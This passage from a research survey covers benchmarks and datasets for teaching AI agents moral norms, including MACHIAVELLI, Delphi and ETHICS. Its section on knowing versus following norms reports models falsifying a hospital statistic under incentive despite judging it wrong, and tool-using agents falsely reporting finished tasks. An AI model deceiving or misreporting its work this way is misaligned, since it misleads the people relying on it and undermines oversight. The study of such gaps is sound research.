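Later work narrowed the gap by tying moral labels to what happens in a game. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventures with moral labels added to the source code, so the label depends on the event an action triggers, however the player phrases the command. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used these games to test an agent called GALAD. GALAD uses language models trained on social common sense to limit its options to actions acceptable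 in the current situation, rather than adjusting rewards. It behaved harmfully 25% less often than strong competing methods and did 4% better at the games than the best previous agents. Good behaviour therefore doesn't have to bring losses as heavy as those in Clerk World, although Clerk World was built so that helping would hurt the agent's performance.

MACHIAVELLI is a larger benchmark of 134 text games, with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other violations attached to individual choices. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, revived policy shaping for these games with a sounder formula. Their classifiers read the situation as well as the proposed action, and their rule mixes probabilities:

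chance of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

Here α runs from 0, where the classifier has no effect, to 1, where the agent has no effect. Probabilities can't be negative, so the reversal in the shooting example disappears. If softmax also turns that example's classifier differences into probabilities, shooting has a probability of 27% under the classifier and 73% under the agent. With α at 0.5, the result is 50% whichever pair of preference scores the actor started with.

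Mujtaba and colleagues compared their method with an "artificial conscience", an earlier technique that subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value during training when a classifier predicts harm. The table shows averages over ten games. Points are shown as a percentage of the maximum, and the violation score is 100 for an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
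| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |

Policy shaping produced the fewest violations, but at full strength the agent played no better than chance. The artificial conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points. The averages understate shaping's effect on the violations it targeted, because each shaped agent was steering away from only one type. When the target was killing, for example, the score for killing fell from 162 to 50. Shaping also lets a designer change the target without retraining the agent.

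*Story Shaping*, a 2023 system by Peng and colleagues, uses stories again, but without a classifier. A person supplies one example story, such as a morning routine of breakfast and a shower before work. The program turns it into a knowledge graph, a collection of simple relations such as "you drink coffee", and builds a second graph from the game's output as the agent plays. The agent earns a bonus whenever a new relation in the game matches one in the story. Because the bonus is added to the game's score, the agent can earn it for an action that the game doesn't reward, which isn't possible with GG-pos or GG-mix.

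The story need not match the game exactly. For example, it may mention coffee when the house in the game has none. The graph also does not record the order of events, so the agent learns the order by trial and error. Story Shaping needs only one story, while Quixote needed dozens, but both methods are narrow in scope and depend on well-chosen examples.

### Knowing the norm and following it

Al Nahian's agents used one network to judge actions and another to choose them. A modern language model does both, which might seem to solve the problem, since a model that can already judge what people consider acceptable could act on those judgments.

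Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in an October 2026 experiment, *Principled Under Pressure*, with a plan written in advance and 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the wait is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the money. The model first answers as an observer, saying which of several options Dana should choose. In a separate session, it answers as Dana, with the same facts and options. Each scenario also has a version without the incentive, to show how much of any difference between the two answers comes from the change in point of view alone.

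OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In 19% of the scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson selected for analysis, the model usually took the option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the twins. Among the 100 scenarios that could be compared directly, the incentive accounted for about ten percentage points, with an uncertainty range that extends down to zero. On a more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigned to each option, the effect was 5.4 points, with a range from 2.1 to 8.6.

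The selection favoured scenarios in which the model showed at least some tendency to misbehave, so the 19% is not an estimate of how often such models misbehave. The observer could also reason before answering, whereas Dana had to reply with a single letter. But the twins have the same difference, so it can't easily explain the extra violations under pressure.

The gap between judgement and action depended on how developers finished training a model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same underlying Llama model, showed no detectable gap, and neither did two other models. OLMo-3 and Llama chose the violation less often when they had to reason about the stakes before acting. But reasoning mostly moved OLMo-3 towards the written rule, even in scenarios where following the rule hurt someone who was absent.

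Other researchers are less hopeful about reasoning. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models express with the dialogue they then write in 4,941 scenarios, and finds a mismatch that persists even when the models reason explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. That favours the basic idea behind GG-shaped, which is to check behaviour when the agent chooses an action instead of relying on what it has learned.

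People have a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models and 55 Americans a standard questionnaire about their values, then asked them to choose between courses of action in dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, after excluding eight who failed attention checks. These low correlations are limited evidence of hypocrisy, because someone can value tradition in general and still have a good reason to set it aside in a particular dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson avoids that ambiguity by asking about the same choice twice.

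In all three studies the "action" is a piece of text, either a chosen option or a line of dialogue. Agents with real tools can also misreport what they did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week laboratory trial by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty researchers worked with autonomous agents that could send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. In Al Nahian's games, people other than the agent wrote the sentences that the classifier judged. If an agent writes its own, even a classifier that works perfectly will approve a false report of good behaviour.

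## How does the method compare with other collections of moral judgements, and whose norms does each teach?

Al Nahian's classifier could be trained on any collection of acts that people have labelled good or bad, not just *Goofus & Gallant*, and several are far larger than the comic. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test of whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected everyday rules of behaviour. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains pairs of actions, one good and one bad, that crowd workers wrote to serve the same goal. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) combined these three collections with two others into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which was used to train Delphi, a model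 that gives a verdict on whatever act a user describes.

| Collection | Source of the text | Who judged | Size | Form of the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | A US children's magazine | The magazine's writers | 1,387 sentences | Normative or non-normative | Studying before watching TV: normative |
| ETHICS | Crowd workers, Reddit | Crowd workers, Reddit voters | Over 130,000 examples | Mostly yes or no, some rankings | Returning extra change: honest |
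| Social Chemistry 101 | Reddit, an advice column, short stories | Crowd workers | 292,000 rules | A written rule with 12 attributes | "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" |
| Moral Stories | Crowd workers | The same workers | 12,000 stories | A norm, with one action that follows it and one that breaks it | Walking a dog on or off its leash |
| Delphi's Norm Bank | Five earlier collections | Mostly crowd workers | 1.7 million judgements | A short verdict, yes or no, or a comparison | Killing a bear to save a child: OK |

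The larger collections overlap. Moral Stories took its norms from Social Chemistry 101, and the Norm Bank includes both. Talat, Blix and colleagues point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that all five of Delphi's sources relied at least partly on the discussion site Reddit. Agreement between two of these collections about an act is therefore not independent evidence of what people think.

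### Results from the larger collections

ETHICS covers justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common sense. In the common-sense part, a model reads a first-person account and decides whether the narrator clearly did something wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided real dilemmas and discarded scenarios their workers disagreed on.

Each model was tested on an ordinary set and on a hard set filtered to reduce superficial cues. The best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary set and 47.9% on the hard one, where guessing would average 24.2%. On common sense, the standard-sized version of BERT fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

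BERT had probably learned more than that drop suggests, because this kind of filter tends to favour examples that similar models get wrong. A program that averaged word vectors fell to 44.0%, well below chance. GPT-3, an early large OpenAI model that saw only a few examples of the task, fell much less, from 73.3% to 66.0%. Even so, BERT's drop is a reason to be careful with the comic-trained classifier's high score, because that score came from an ordinary test.

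For the part on well-being, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. The model learns to give each scenario s a number U(s). For every pair in which people preferred s₁ to s₂, training reduces the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The loss shrinks as the preferred scenario's score rises further above the other's. However, the learned values were erratic. One model scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, and rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. The comic-trained classifier is therefore not the only model that is sensitive to wording.

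Social Chemistry 101 attaches several rules to one situation, and they can conflict. For punching a friend who stole from you, the rules include that injuring people is unacceptable, that people shouldn't steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, and recorded whether the act is legal and how much social pressure they feel to do it or avoid it. People sometimes feel strong pressure over an act they consider morally neutral, and a single label would not show this difference.

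Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write such rules for new situations. People rated the rules from one of these models, T5, about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance. The models were worse at writing rules to a specification. When asked for a rule about an act that carries a given level of cultural pressure, the best model had an F1 score of only 0.42 out of 1.

In one of the Moral Stories, James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her for an hour on her leash, or let her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian. Both actions achieve his goal, so a model can't identify the good one by its effectiveness. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, classified between 79% and 84% of actions correctly from the action alone, depending on how the researchers split the data. When it also received the norm, accuracy rose to between 87% and 92%. The situation and the goal added another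 one to four points.

This partly supports the complaint that the comic-trained classifier lacks context. But most of the improvement came from the norm, and a model given the norm only needs to check whether the action fits it. A deployed agent would still need to find the right norm. Adding the consequences raised accuracy to 99%, mainly because workers gave good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones.

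Delphi's judgements can change sensibly with small changes in the description. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, it was right 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3. Delphi was trained on other examples from that collection and GPT-3 was not, so some of the gap may come from Delphi's exposure to the annotators' phrasing. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also used Delphi to steer agents in text games, as Al Nahian's group did with its own classifier.

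### Is a small, curated source better?

Al Nahian and colleagues argued in 2022, and again in 2025, for using the comic rather than these collections. They say that text from the web carries the prejudices of online communities and that crowd workers are not experts. Each strip has a specific lesson, so a few hundred strips may give a clearer signal than a large and noisy collection. They also object that Delphi gives no principle for its verdicts, and that the norms in Moral Stories are too specific, such as returning a jar of sugar after borrowing it.

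The worry about bias is justified. Jiang and colleagues themselves report that Delphi is prone to "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". But Al Nahian's group also relied on crowd workers and the web. Crowd workers labelled its transfer tests and described the actions in its games, and GPT-4o, which learned largely from web text, chose the principles in the 2025 dataset. Reddit posts can also be curated. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, though such a filter can't correct for who uses the site.

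The complaint about principles applies to Delphi more than to its training data. Every item in Moral Stories includes the relevant norm, and each rule in Social Chemistry 101 is labelled with the broad moral concern it involves, such as fairness or loyalty. Even Delphi's short answers sometimes hint at a reason. For example, it classed throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

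Forbes and colleagues wanted rules that were neither too narrow nor too vague. In their instructions, they rejected "It's rude to be cheap" and approved a rule that it is usually OK not to tip cashiers in grocery stores. A short list of broad principles is easier for a classifier to learn, but a principle like "be polite" doesn't specify whether an agent should tip.

The comic's greatest weakness is its narrow range of situations. The Norm Bank has over 1,200 times as many items, and many concern adult life. Social Chemistry 101 includes withdrawing a wedding invitation and warning a colleague about smoking, while ETHICS covers what a teacher owes to students and when someone may treat two people differently. The classifier can learn about fairness and honesty from a strip about two boys, but it must then apply them to jobs, marriages and money without examples.

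Hendrycks and colleagues thought that even their 130,000 examples were enough to measure a model's ethical knowledge but not to give it that knowledge. Al Nahian's group needs less than that for a normative prior. In a 2025 paper, the group argued that large crowdsourced collections have often performed poorly. The paper doesn't compare a model trained on the comic with one trained on a rival collection, so whether curation makes up for size is still open.

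### The case against Delphi

Talat and colleagues object to computing moral verdicts at all, and much of their argument also applies to the comic. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say about an act. Talat and colleagues reply that giving users a verdict that something is wrong is prescriptive, whatever the model's makers intended.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues place Delphi within the philosopher John Rawls's account of ethics, in which people test common judgements against principles of justice and revise both. Delphi supplies only the common judgements, and the researchers call it a first step. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but the verdicts users receive have not been tested against those principles.

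The objection is even harder to avoid with *Goofus & Gallant*. Al Nahian and colleagues also called their approach descriptive in 2021, but the magazine strip is meant to prescribe how children should behave, and its standards may be stricter than what most Americans expect of each other. The group also goes further than Delphi's makers did with their public demonstration, because it uses the verdicts to shape what an agent does.

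Talat and colleagues also argue that an average of opinions can't replace ethics, because people revise their norms through argument and dissent. Delphi's annotators settled disagreements by majority vote among three people. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral philosophy, relays a similar complaint that such training mixes conflicting views without stating which values it encodes. The comic largely avoids this problem because its labels come from one publisher, but it contains no dissent. Models also have difficulty detecting disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested three models on separating about 1,000 contentious scenarios from clear ones, and the models scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where chance is 50%.

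Some of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral ones, such as a piece of medical advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad) and a religious rule (a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee). The comic mixes categories too. The sample principles that Al Nahian's group gave its annotators in 2022 included looking after one's health and not eating food off the ground. This hardly matters for a household robot, because people would want it to respect hygiene as well as honesty, but it matters more if someone reads the label "non-normative" as a moral judgement.

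Finally, nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues reply in effect that leaving morality out isn't neutral, since software already screens job applicants and drives cars, faster and on a larger scale than people can supervise. That is a good argument for giving such systems some sense of what people object to, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a bad verdict. Highlights allowed researchers to use its strips, but its writers were judging children, not deciding what a machine should do.

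### Whose norms?

All five collections mainly reflect English-speaking countries, above all the United States. The annotators for ETHICS came from the US, Canada and Britain. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and noted that people elsewhere may judge a greeting with a kiss on the cheek quite differently. Western ethical values also dominate the design of artificial moral agents, according to an earlier survey cited by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*.

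Norms about clear cases may be fairly similar across cultures. Annotators in India matched the ETHICS labels on 93.9% of the ordinary common-sense test. Hendrycks and colleagues take the remaining 6.1% as a sign of some cultural disagreement, though part of it could be error. The high agreement is weak evidence about contested norms, because the researchers had already removed scenarios on which their own workers disagreed.

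Norms also differ among people in one country. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from those the AI's developers had written. An "American" classifier would still have to favour some Americans' expectations over others'.

Norms also change over time. Frazier and colleagues had to remove openly racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which helped reduce it from 1,462 plot points to 900. The newest *Goofus & Gallant* strip in the corpus is now nine years old. In 2021 the group warned that behaviour that was once normative may no longer be.

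Nothing in the training procedure is American, so another society could substitute its own corpus, as the group says. Al Nahian and colleagues conceded in 2021 that suitable corpora are "not particularly common", but some exist. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese dataset for testing how well models understand ethics, and it cites an earlier Japanese collection on common-sense morality. Its developers warn that it may only partly reflect Japanese morality, that it may contain gender bias, and that a high score doesn't prove understanding.

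Adapting the method to Japanese norms, for example, would require new test games as well as a new corpus, because the group designed its three games around Western ideals of good behaviour. Someone would also have to choose which corpus represents Japanese norms, or which to use for an agent whose customers come from several countries.

GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' ratings well in Strimling and colleagues' study, so a general-purpose language model might remove the need for a corpus, but it is hard to establish whether it can do the same for other cultures. Li reports that Khan and colleagues (2025) examined the surveys researchers use to measure a model's cultural alignment and found them unreliable. Results changed with details of the test, and some apparent alignment came from the test's design. Agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others, and prompts didn't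 reliably make a model adopt a culture's outlook.

### Swapping the labels

Frazier and colleagues warn that someone could swap the comic's labels and train a model to classify Goofus's bad behaviour as good. That model could push a text generator towards trolling, or a robot towards harmful actions. They suggest that more demonstrations of good behaviour might correct such an agent before its training ends, but this would help only if the person training the agent wanted to correct it.

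Any labelled collection carries the same risk, and with Moral Stories the labels don't need to be swapped. Emelin and colleagues trained models on it to write both actions that follow a norm and actions that break one. Human judges gave their best method 0.92 out of 1 for following the norm when asked for a good action, and 0.86 for breaking it when asked for a bad one.

### Verdicts and reasons

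Most developers of widely used AI systems now teach values through preferences, according to Li. People or other models compare possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Li objects that preferences can be fleeting or misinformed, and that a record of what someone chose leaves out their reasons.

Philosophers distinguish thin concepts such as "bad", which mostly just evaluate, from thick ones such as "cruel", which also describe what is wrong. "Normative" and "non-normative" are thin labels, while the group's principles, such as politeness, are thicker. Li also cites a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) to include a justification with each value, so that people can question whether a norm should be accepted.

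*Goofus & Gallant* mostly leaves readers to work out why a behaviour is right or wrong. A child who sees Gallant studying before he watches television can ask a parent why that matters, but the classifier receives only the sentence and its label.
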